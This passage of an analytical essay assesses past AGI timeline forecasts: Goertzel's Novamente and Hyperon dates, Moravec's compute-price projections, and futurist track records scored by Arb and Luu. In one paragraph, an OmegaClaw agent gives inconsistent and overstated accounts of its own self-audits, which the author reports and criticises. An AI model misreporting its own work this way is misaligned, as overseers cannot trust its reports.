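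Luck also explains a correct AGI forecast more easily than it explains the success of Sommerfeld's formula. His formula matched many spectral lines very precisely, which is hard to attribute to luck. A forecast that names the right decade for AGI gets only one thing right, and the habit of naming dates about twenty years ahead would produce a correct decade more than a third of the time. A correct decade therefore can't show that any particular premise was sound.

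### Excuses for failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how forecasters treat their own mistakes. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. He later wrote, in a summary quoted by the software engineer Dan Luu, that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

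Tetlock also asked experts about forecasts that had failed, and found that they changed their minds less than their own earlier statements implied they should. Some said they were wrong only about the timing and the event was still coming. Others said they were almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Still others said that the conditions for the forecast had never held, or that they had made the safer of two possible mistakes. Any of these defenses can be true in a given case. Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been wrong often said they were almost right, while those who had been right seldom said they were almost wrong.

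A forecaster can defend his theory by saying he was "off on timing", or his date by saying he had the "right date, wrong route". In both cases somebody decides after the event which half of the forecast was important. A forecaster who may use both excuses can almost always claim credit, whether his own design produces AGI late, in 2060, or neural networks produce it on time, in 2027.

There are two differences, though. A date can fail publicly, while people can say "it is still coming" indefinitely. And a date sometimes doesn't depend on the route. Luu describes an argument by Gerard O'Neill, who wrote about the future in the 1980s, that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would also have worked. If several routes lead to the same result at about the same time, a wrong guess about the route barely affects the predicted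 date. But O'Neill was not good at recognising such cases, since he expected many space colonies by about 2010.

### The 2022 dispute over futurists

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was in a dispute over how accurate long-range forecasts have been. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people are bad at predicting so far ahead. So he asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right.

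Arb's project took about eight weeks. It gathered roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction and pulled out the predictions with search patterns and by hand. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1 (generally known already) to 5 (no trend to go on). Arb usually gave undated predictions the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The table uses Karnofsky's figures for predictions at least 30 years ahead, from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The second-last column is a stricter count from the same figures, with ambiguous cases and near misses counted as wrong.

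| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, stricter count | Right among difficult predictions, leaving out ambiguous cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov said that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and called the overall record "fine". Leech (2022) was slightly less favorable in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, writing that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

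Luu was much harsher. He graded the old predictions of well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list, taking each prediction as written. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, had the highest score, with 10% correct, followed by Kurzweil with 7% (4 of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku with 3%. Others had made too few testable predictions for a reliable percentage. Luu compared them with people he remembered as accurate. Steve Yegge, a programmer, got about 4.5 out of 9. Bryan Caplan, an economist, reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who made rash claims.

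In his percentages, Luu gives credit for a correct outcome even if the forecaster expected the wrong mechanism. He judges the reasoning separately, in prose, and that part of his work is the most relevant to AGI forecasts. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that software would remain full of bugs, but his reason was that programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new chips, which causes hardly any bugs. He was also roughly right that the price of phone lines would fall, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Luu blames this kind of mistake on knowing a subject only at the level of buzzwords. By contrast, Yegge and the Microsoft executives of the 1990s, whom Luu admires, knew in detail how their industry worked.

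Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about what to count. Karnofsky leaves out near misses, while Luu counts them as misses. Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, but Luu would not grade them because they could not have been wrong. These choices can't explain the whole gap, since the three writers still score 28% to 40% on the stricter count. Karnofsky and Luu were also mostly grading different people, and Luu says the three writers did better than the futurists he graded.

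They were also asking different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to come true, and he treated overconfidence as a separate fault. The distinction matters for judging *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that had some interesting ideas but overstated their reliability. About 45% of its forecasts came true, but Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thinks Kahn and Wiener presented them with 90% to 95% confidence. At 90%, their average log score would be −1.31, which is worse than the −0.69 they would have got by giving every forecast 50%.

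Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work so he could judge forecasts that can't be checked yet. Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasts to do better than Asimov's because today's forecasters put in thousands of hours and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the reasoning behind it is no better than the futurists' was. He is right about that, but his comparison is weak evidence for his explanation of why some forecasters did better. He picked the accurate forecasters partly because he remembered them as accurate, and one of them, Yegge, was mostly looking five to ten years ahead.

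Karnofsky admits that he has no clear standard for what share of correct predictions would be good. A forecast of a single date is even harder to judge, because there is no record of hits and misses to average, and the forecaster's reasoning is nearly all the evidence available.

### Three questions for each forecast

Selective credit and Luu's way of reading reasons lead to three questions about each AGI forecast:

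1. Which premise produced the date?
2. Did that premise hold?
3. Would the date have moved if the forecaster had corrected the premise that failed?

A forecast's date came from a premise if changing that premise would have changed the date. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 estimated that the brain had 100,000 times the computing power that a certain sum could buy, and that the power this sum could buy doubled every 18 months. Closing the gap would take 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years, giving 2025. He also expected programmers to design the software by hand, but he calculated the year from the two hardware estimates, assuming only that the software would be ready by then.

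Suppose the doubling time is two years and AGI needs only 1/32 of the computing power he assumed. Correcting both numbers gives 2023, so his forecast still looks excellent. But correcting only the doubling time gives 2033, and correcting only the brain estimate gives 2017. His errors cancelled, as Yourgrau and Mandelstam thought Sommerfeld's did, and he deserves little credit for a date that depended on their cancelling.

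A forecast whose route failed also has to be recalculated. If a network has to learn what programmers were supposed to write, the learning takes computing power, possibly far more than running the finished system does. The forecaster has to add that computing power to his estimate before anyone can tell whether his date stays in the right decade. A builder who got his date from his own design usually has nothing left to recalculate once the design has failed, so if AGI then arrives on time by another route, he got the date right by luck.

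## Ben Goertzel's integrative architectures

Ben Goertzel expected AGI soon because he thought he knew how to build it. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The Singularity is the supposed point at which smarter-than-human machines advance technology too fast for people to take a meaningful part in it. AGI has to come first, so the title implies AGI by 2016 at the latest.

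### The dates and their conditions

Goertzel gave versions of this talk for several years, reducing the number of years left as time passed. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" among the talks at the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human AI, where he spoke in 2007. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the 2009 summit live and reported that he now had seven years left, though the original ten had applied only "if we really tried". All three versions give 2016, so he was keeping to one date rather than moving it back each year. Ten years was a bold forecast, well short of the 15 to 25 that people habitually named, and 2016 passed without AGI.

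In the talk printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) also guessed that emulating the human brain would not produce AGI until about 2040, because nobody understood how the brain does its higher thinking. He thought computer-science methods could be much faster and "could quite possibly" produce powerful AGI by 2020, given a concerted funding effort that he said was not happening. He had no time to explain his reasoning and joked that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". He said his own project might get there in five years, around 2012, if it got enough money and everything went right.

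In an interview that October, published as *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), Goertzel said that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 "should be patently achievable" with a concerted focus.

The year 2020 is therefore the only one of these dates that falls in the 2020s, and it is hard to count as a correct forecast. Goertzel offered it as a year by which AGI could already exist, and the best-known language model that year was GPT-3. People who agree with Agüera y Arcas that the first models with a general command of language were AGI could say that Goertzel was almost exactly right, but Goertzel doesn't accept that such models are AGI.

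His later dates fall in the right decade, but he gave them after ChatGPT. In 2024, at a conference in Panama, he said human-level AI would probably come in 2029 or 2030 and might come in 2027. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he gave three reasons: Ray Kurzweil's projections, the progress of language models, and his current project. *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, January 2026) gives 2027–28 as his best guess. In a debate that year with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he endorsed Kurzweil's date of 2029 and allowed for anything from 2027 to about 2032.

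Goertzel told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 when Kurzweil's book came out in 2005. The printed talk makes this doubtful, because he introduced his dates as "a potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions and none of them was 2029. He may have thought that 2029 was about right if nobody made a special effort, but in his statements from 2006 to 2009 he gave only earlier dates for computer-science methods and a later one for brain emulation.

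### Novamente's design

Novamente, the project that might have taken five years, was a large program that Goertzel and his colleagues began in 2001. He had rejected the older kind of AI in which programmers type in knowledge as rules, because he thought it absurd to write down by hand everything a human-like mind has to know. Novamente was supposed to learn its knowledge, while the programmers designed the memory that held it and the methods that worked on it.

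The memory was a single store called the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. In a simulated house, one node might stand for a ball, another for a sofa, and a link for the fact that the ball is under the sofa. A link could also connect to another link, so the system could represent a player's belief that the ball is under the sofa. Nodes and links also had numbers attached, such as how probable a statement was.

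Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) drew conclusions from uncertain statements in this store. Suppose the system has seen a player throw something round (A). It wants to know whether the player would like the thing back (C), and it has learned what players do with balls (B). A simple form of the calculation is:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

If round thrown things are balls 90% of the time, and players want back 80% of balls and 20% of other things, the estimated chance that players want a round thrown thing back is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The formula assumes that being round and thrown makes no difference beyond whether the thing is a ball. PLN would then add the conclusion to the Atomspace, where other parts of the system could use it.

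A second method, MOSES, learned small programs, such as a routine for fetching. It scored each program in a population of candidates on the task, built a statistical model of what the best ones had in common, and used the model to generate the next population. MOSES began as the doctoral thesis of Moshe Looks, a member of Goertzel's circle.

The third method, economic attention allocation, determined which knowledge and procedures received processing time. Each item in the store held an amount of artificial currency, which grew when the item was useful to the system and shrank over time when it was not. This directed processing to whatever was currently relevant.

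### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel told Nason that each of these methods could in principle produce a thinking machine by itself, but that none would do so on a realistic computer. The obstacle is combinatorial explosion. If ten known facts could extend a line of reasoning at every step, there are ten billion possible lines of ten steps, and each additional step multiplies that number by ten. MOSES has the same problem, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

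His answer was that when one method got stuck, it would hand part of the problem to another, which he called cognitive synergy. MOSES could learn which inferences tended to be useful, so that PLN could ignore the rest. Knowledge from long-term memory could help MOSES choose which kinds of program to try. In the example above, a helper that discards eight of the ten options at each step leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lines of reasoning, which a computer can check in an instant.

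This is a sensible idea, but its success depends on how good the helper is. If the helper keeps the right option 90% of the time at each step, the right line of ten steps survives with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The number of lines also still grows exponentially, though more slowly. Goertzel accepted that the explosion would come back for very large problems. The open question was where PLN and MOSES would get guidance good enough for ordinary ones. In 2007 outsiders could hardly judge his answer, because the full account was in a 350-page manuscript that he hadn't decided whether to publish.

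He also planned to teach the system by having it control a character in a virtual world, where it would start with the abilities of an infant and learn from the people it met. He hoped it would have millions of teachers, and compared this with the way Google had become useful by exploiting the links people put on their web pages. This was one of his better guesses, since language models later acquired most of their knowledge from things people had already put online, although they learned it by predicting text rather than by interacting with people in a virtual world.

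### What the team built

In early 2007 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of Novamente. The system had been a spare-time project for most of its life and had only recently gained three full-time workers. Its character in a simulated world could play fetch, and the team was testing whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed. Customers, including the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's intelligence command, had paid for work that used parts of the system to analyse data and language. Goertzel said that these jobs did not get to the essence of general intelligence, and that no customer wanted to fund the rest.

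At the 2009 summit, Goertzel showed a virtual dog and discussed the ambiguity of ordinary language. The New Atlantis's reporter was unimpressed, because AI researchers had been working on that problem since the field began. At the end, he said the project needed money and C++ programmers.

The team had meanwhile released much of the code in 2008 as the open-source project OpenCog. Volunteers added to it, most importantly Linas Vepstas, whose program for finding patterns in the Atomspace grew into a small programming system. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, recounts this history, including some limited practical uses, mainly in language and signal processing, and then growing trouble with scale and ease of use. Two developers who connected OpenCog to a neural-network library found that OpenCog was much slower than the networks, especially when the networks ran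 on graphics chips. By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild the system almost from scratch.

The result, Hyperon, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. MeTTa programs are themselves part of the Atomspace, so the system can inspect and rewrite them like its other knowledge. The team also built a version that spreads large Atomspaces over several machines, and by 2023 they had tested a prototype on five servers with 300 million nodes and links, using simple AI algorithms. Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers, named two remaining problems: scaling such networks to the amount of information that language models take in, and avoiding the brittleness of older symbolic AI. At the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025, Goertzel (2025) still presented Hyperon as "a practical path" to AGI.

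In 2026 the team produced OmegaClaw, an AI agent that combines ordinary language models with a memory and some reasoning built on Hyperon. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first thing to come out of Hyperon that an average person can chat with. One copy, named Max Botnick, read a mathematical paper about honesty that Goertzel had written with help from language models. It objected that an agent can't correct false beliefs it can't detect, and cited an earlier audit in which it had failed to notice errors in its beliefs about itself. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper. He found it remarkable that the agent had connected abstract mathematics with its own history.

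The exchange is weak evidence for the architecture. In one message the agent wrote that five of its seven beliefs had been inflated and that a colleague's challenge had exposed them. In a later message it said the colleague had caught two of the seven. Goertzel repeats both figures without explaining the difference. An agent recalling the incident from a reliable memory should have given one account, whereas a language model producing plausible text could easily give two. The agent also told Goertzel that it had written code to audit itself for contradictions, but the scheduled audits were "validated but dormant". Goertzel says the agent is "totally not human-level AGI yet".

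Whether cognitive synergy works also remains unknown. Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, published after the AGI conference of 2026, proposes that groups of OmegaClaw agents help to build their own successors. They would add one mechanism at a time, compare the new version with the old, and keep the mechanism only if it helped. With two mechanisms, X and Y, they would test the system with neither, with each alone and with both. There is synergy if

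score with both − score with X − score with Y + score with neither

is greater than zero. This is a good experiment, and it is the one that Goertzel's theory has needed since the 2000s. But he says that his team does not yet have the set of tests, and he lists among the possible failures that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize". He also suggests that twenty mechanisms together might produce a jump in ability that any nineteen would not. If so, a disappointing result with nineteen would prove little, though he does expect most good mechanisms to show some benefit earlier.

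Peter Voss, another builder who spoke at the summit, founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001 to create a general learning system with a single integrated design. The company's best-known commercial product was software that answers telephone calls for businesses. Like Goertzel, Voss set out to build general intelligence and sold narrower products along the way, which suggests that Goertzel's difficulties were not unique to Novamente.

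### Did integration return?

Goertzel's best defence is that AI companies have ended up building integrated systems. A modern agent combines a language model with search tools, a code interpreter and memory that lasts between sessions. He told Shapira that mathematical and programming agents work because a code interpreter or a proof checker connects the model's output to reality. He also pointed to some 600,000 lines of accidentally leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and described the code as "neural-symbolic hackery" added to the language model.

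This is partly right, and mathematics is the best example. A language model proposes the next steps of a proof, which saves a proof checker from searching billions of useless ones, and the checker rejects any steps that don't follow. That is very close to what Goertzel meant by cognitive synergy. But he expected a logic engine and an evolutionary learner to guide each other, whereas in these agents nearly all the guidance comes from a huge network trained on data. The length of Claude Code's program is also poor evidence, because much of the code in any such product handles files, permissions and the display.

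The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark makes it possible to compare the contributions of the model and the surrounding software. It puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The software that connects the AI to the environment, called a harness, passes on what the AI sees, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember.

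In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes the Standard harness as one that lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 62.7% with it, at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000, presumably because it could reuse earlier work.

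So better software around the same model added 37 points, a large effect that anyone who thinks only the model matters has to explain. But better models added 62 points in six months, from the best model's score of about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March to 62.7%, on terms that ARC Prize treats as comparable.

These two gains don't settle how to divide the credit, because a harness may help some models more than others. A commenter called intenex on the forum Hacker News provided a rough check by quoting an estimate from the benchmark's scorecard for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

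| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points on the Standard harness and about 70 on the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, so the model matters more in both comparisons. The model and harness also show synergy by Goertzel's own test, since changing both from Sol on the Standard harness adds about 15 points more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. The 15 points are a rough figure because one of the four scores is a secondhand estimate and scores are capped at 100%. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with this kind of memory, in which case the model and the harness are not really separate causes.

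The better harness also adds something much simpler than Novamente. As ARC Prize describes it, the addition has no logic engine, evolutionary learner or designed network of knowledge. It mainly stops the model from losing its earlier thoughts. This supports Goertzel's belief that an intelligent agent needs a good memory, but is little evidence for the other parts of his design.

ARC Prize's observations of how Astra played are more favourable to Goertzel. Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic models, wrote the rules of each game as logical statements, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Goertzel had long held that general intelligence needs explicit, structured knowledge of this kind, which many enthusiasts for neural networks had doubted. But Astra produced the symbols itself, without OpenAI having to build an Atomspace, so the result supports symbolic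 reasoning as a way of thinking but not an architecture in which programmers design it.

### What Goertzel thinks of language models

In the debate, Goertzel placed himself between critics of language models such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who think the models lead away from AGI, and people who expect AGI from larger models with a few additions. He wants a separate reasoning system to query a language model as a "knowledge oracle". In most current agents, by contrast, the language model controls the system. OmegaClaw still relies on language models for conversation, with what he calls a thin layer of Hyperon's memory and reasoning on top.

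His main objection is that companies train a model and then freeze its weights. People learn continually, but a network that keeps training on new data tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies compensate by storing notes outside the model. Goertzel thinks this makes commercial sense but won't produce AGI, which he thinks needs better learning algorithms as well as scale. He also thinks the models lack creativity and says companies have little reason to fix this, because they can automate much of the economy without it.

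Some of Goertzel's earlier objections have held up poorly. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that language models had difficulty with the systematic, many-step reasoning that groundbreaking mathematics requires. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would help with long-unsolved mathematical problems that year, possibly including the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. He can reply that the mathematical systems use proof checkers, so they are more than language models. But the models themselves have also become much better at reasoning, and a critic who credits every success to the added components could never conclude that the model was enough.

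The lack of continual learning is a stronger objection, because people learn continually and current models do it badly. Companies may be able to work around this limitation. The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frozen model with a good memory of its own reasoning can master something new, at least over the length of a game.

By September 2026 he thought the field was close to AGI. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, an essay against the proposed slowdown, Goertzel (2026) wrote that AI had come so close to human-level generality that an old worry of philosophers was now a matter for senators and stock markets. Since he still thinks language models alone won't reach AGI, he must expect either that the companies will soon add what is missing or that somebody else will overtake them. He told Shapira that he thinks he can reach it first.

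### The premise behind the dates

Goertzel based his dates mainly on the premise that Novamente's design was correct. When Nason asked why he would succeed where others had failed, he answered, "we got the AGI design right". He also said that most earlier AGI projects had failed because their concepts were wrong, and that neither hardware nor the simplicity of virtual worlds would keep Novamente below human intelligence. That left finishing the program and teaching it, which he expected to go faster than raising a child.

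The evidence since then contradicts that premise. Goertzel's team found OpenCog too slow and hard to scale, and rebuilt it. After more than twenty years of work on the design and its successors, the synergy at its centre is still a hypothesis.

The defence of Goertzel's forecast is that he never got the money. Asked about the missed ten-year forecast, he told Shapira that "the species certainly didn't" try hard enough. The unmet condition makes his forecast void, but he named no sum or number of researchers, so he could blame any failure on a lack of effort. His earlier company, Webmind, provides some evidence about what more resources would have done. It employed more than 120 people in the late 1990s on a philosophically similar system, and he says it failed because the technology of the time was inadequate. That explanation is hard to reconcile with his confidence, only a few years later,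 that hardware wouldn't be the limit.

On a more generous reading, "we" means everybody and any method counts. Goertzel says that the species is now really trying, and that it started with ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. AGI by the end of 2032 would then fit his ten-year forecast, but it wouldn't show that an effort begun in 2006 would have succeeded in ten years, because that effort would have had much less computing power. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money bought about 250 times as much in 2022 as in 2006. A forecast of "ten years from whenever we start" depends on this difference hardly mattering.

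Goertzel deserves more credit for predicting, in the 2007 talk, that computer-science methods would probably reach AGI before brain emulation did. Large language models borrow the idea of a neuron, but their makers did not have to learn how the brain thinks, so he will have been right if these models lead to AGI. This prediction is much broader than the claim that Novamente would work, and it has no date.

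If Novamente's design was wrong, the 40% already finished was not 40% of an AGI, and the time needed to finish the rest gives no basis for calculating when AGI would arrive. Goertzel's present date of 2029 rests largely on Kurzweil's projections of computing power, which Goertzel left out of his own dates in 2007.

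## Hans Moravec's date from the price of computing

Goertzel's current date for AGI is based on Ray Kurzweil's projections of computing power. Hans Moravec was making such projections before Kurzweil, starting in the 1970s, and Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) describes Kurzweil's as deeply influenced by Moravec's.

Moravec came to the subject as a doctoral student at Stanford, where he worked on a robot cart with a camera. The cart stopped after each metre for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the camera's images. The computer executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that such a machine was already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, or, as he joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding the opposite,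 because the machine was much too slow even for simple vision.

### From the retina to the brain

To find out how fast a computer would have to be, Moravec looked for a piece of the brain whose job programmers already knew how to do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres, and each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina processes ten images a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A computer doing the retina's job therefore needs

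100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain's job needs

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second

Moravec estimated the computing power needed for efficient programs that produce the same results as the brain. His estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one.

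The second step is the weaker of the two. It assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec could have compared numbers of neurons instead. By his figures the retina has 100 million and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹² operations per second. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, which moves the date by ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

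Moravec thought chess supported the larger figure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined chess moves at a speed that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to match, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the power, a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

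### From the brain to the 2020s

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and he saw no reason to spend that on replicating one person when people were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

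Moravec had collected the prices and speeds of 150 computing machines built since 1900. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years for decades, then every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every year by the late 1990s. If $1,000 bought about 100 MIPS in 1998, it had to buy a million times more, which takes 20 doublings. These would take until 2018 at one doubling a year, or until 2028 at one every 18 months. His published forecast, the 2020s, therefore allowed for the pace to slow.

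Moravec used the same data to explain why AI had disappointed people. In a 1970s essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had noted that computers had become vastly more capable in thirty years, while human-level performance seemed no closer in most areas. His explanation, in a 1998 chapter summary for his book *Robot*, was that AI researchers had not been getting the faster computers. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), they used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, so for thirty years a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS.

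Programs improved quickly when the computing power available to them began to rise around 1990. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that found objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so 10,000 MIPS would cut this to under four seconds. These cases are Moravec's best evidence that computing power was holding AI back. However, they all involve perception, and even 10,000 MIPS is only about one ten-thousandth of his figure for a brain.

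### Thirty years of changing dates

Moravec had made versions of this forecast since 1974.

| Forecast made | Speed needed (operations per second) | When a machine would reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, if AI got the effort that went into weapons laboratories |
| 1988, in *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2030 for $1,000 |
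| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s for $1,000 |

The first two rows come from his 2004 account, which differs from his earlier writings on the other two rows. He recalled predicting in *Mind Children* that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030, but the price in the book was $1,000. He also dated the $1,000 machine in *Robot* to about 2030, a little later than the 2020s date in his 1998 paper. The earlier texts are better evidence of what he predicted, and the differences are small for forecasts made decades ahead.

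Moravec's 1974 forecast resembles Goertzel's "if we really, really try", since it depended on an effort as large as the Apollo programme. But Moravec estimated what the effort would cost, and when nobody funded it, he began forecasting when a brain's worth of computing would be so cheap that no special effort was needed, rather than how soon a government could buy it. His later forecasts are testable because they depend on a price trend instead of an unpredictable funding decision, whereas Goertzel's is void.

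Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. That alone should have delayed his date by five years or more. But the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected, which roughly cancelled the delay, so his date stayed about the same. A forecaster who habitually said "in 20 or 30 years" would have given a date ten years later in 1998 than in 1988.

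All these dates are for hardware, and Moravec expected robots with human abilities later. In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, with each generation lasting about a decade. The first would arrive between 2000 and 2010 with 1,000 MIPS, roughly the brainpower of a reptile, and robots would surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years. The headline of Charles Platt's *Wired* profile that year, as recorded in an Elon University database, gave 2040 as the year robots would become as smart as people.

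### Did he forecast AGI in 2010?

Many people know Moravec for predicting AGI for 2010. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, published a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec says in 1988 that strong AI should arrive "somewhere around 2010". Yudkowsky took this to be the forecast in *Mind Children*. Several readers objected. One thought the book implied a date between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars, and another cited a passage on page 68 about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028.

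Moravec wrote in the book that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. So 2010 was his date for an expensive machine that could in principle match a brain. The reader who cited page 68 was closer, but another reader found in the book that the forty years referred to human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer. Two pages later, Moravec described the robot that would work beside people "in half a century". He expected it to reason far better than a person and to see and move about as well as one. That points to about 2038, close to the 2040 in the *Wired* headline.

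The date usually listed as Moravec's first forecast for AGI, 2010, is therefore a misreading, though he encouraged it by writing as if intelligence would come with the hardware. In his 2004 account, he promises to explain how his expectations about "human level robotic intelligence" evolved, but gives only dates for computers. Even if his hardware dates are read as dates for AGI, the one from *Mind Children* is 2020 or 2030.

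AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, an entry in an online list of failed AI predictions, quotes him as confident that exponential growth would lead to "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". It credits the sentence to *Mind Children* but gives no page number, and the sentence contradicts what he wrote in that book about 2030 and about robots half a century away. The quotation should not count as evidence until somebody finds the page.

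### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on the year 2010. He was mostly criticising Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, and he used Moravec as an early example of the same mistake. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available
2. how much people know about building minds
3. how much computing power an AGI needs, given what people know

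Moravec had a graph for the first and nothing for the other two. Suppose that builders who understand intelligence very well could make an AGI with 10¹⁰ operations per second, while builders who barely understand it would need 10²⁰. The brain's 10¹⁴ lies between these figures, but AGI need not arrive when computers reach that speed, because builders might by then know far less than they need to make one at that speed, or far more.

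Yudkowsky was confident that good AI builders would need less computing power than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do only a few steps in sequence and compensates by doing a huge number at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and some tasks take much less computation that way. He also argued that there was no evolutionary reason for human thought to be anywhere near as efficient as possible.

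Chess shows how far programming knowledge can reduce the computing power a task needs. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at grandmaster level. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. Moravec had used Deep Blue's speed to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, and twelve years later better programming had cut the speed needed for chess at that level by a factor of about 10,000.

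Moravec's own hardware forecasts offer another test. According to his 2004 account, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. *Mind Children* had predicted such a machine before 2010, so it arrived several years early, at a little over half the predicted price. No AGI followed. Robotics researchers had no access to such machines, as Moravec could point out, but access probably would not have been enough, since nobody in 2004 knew what to run on them.

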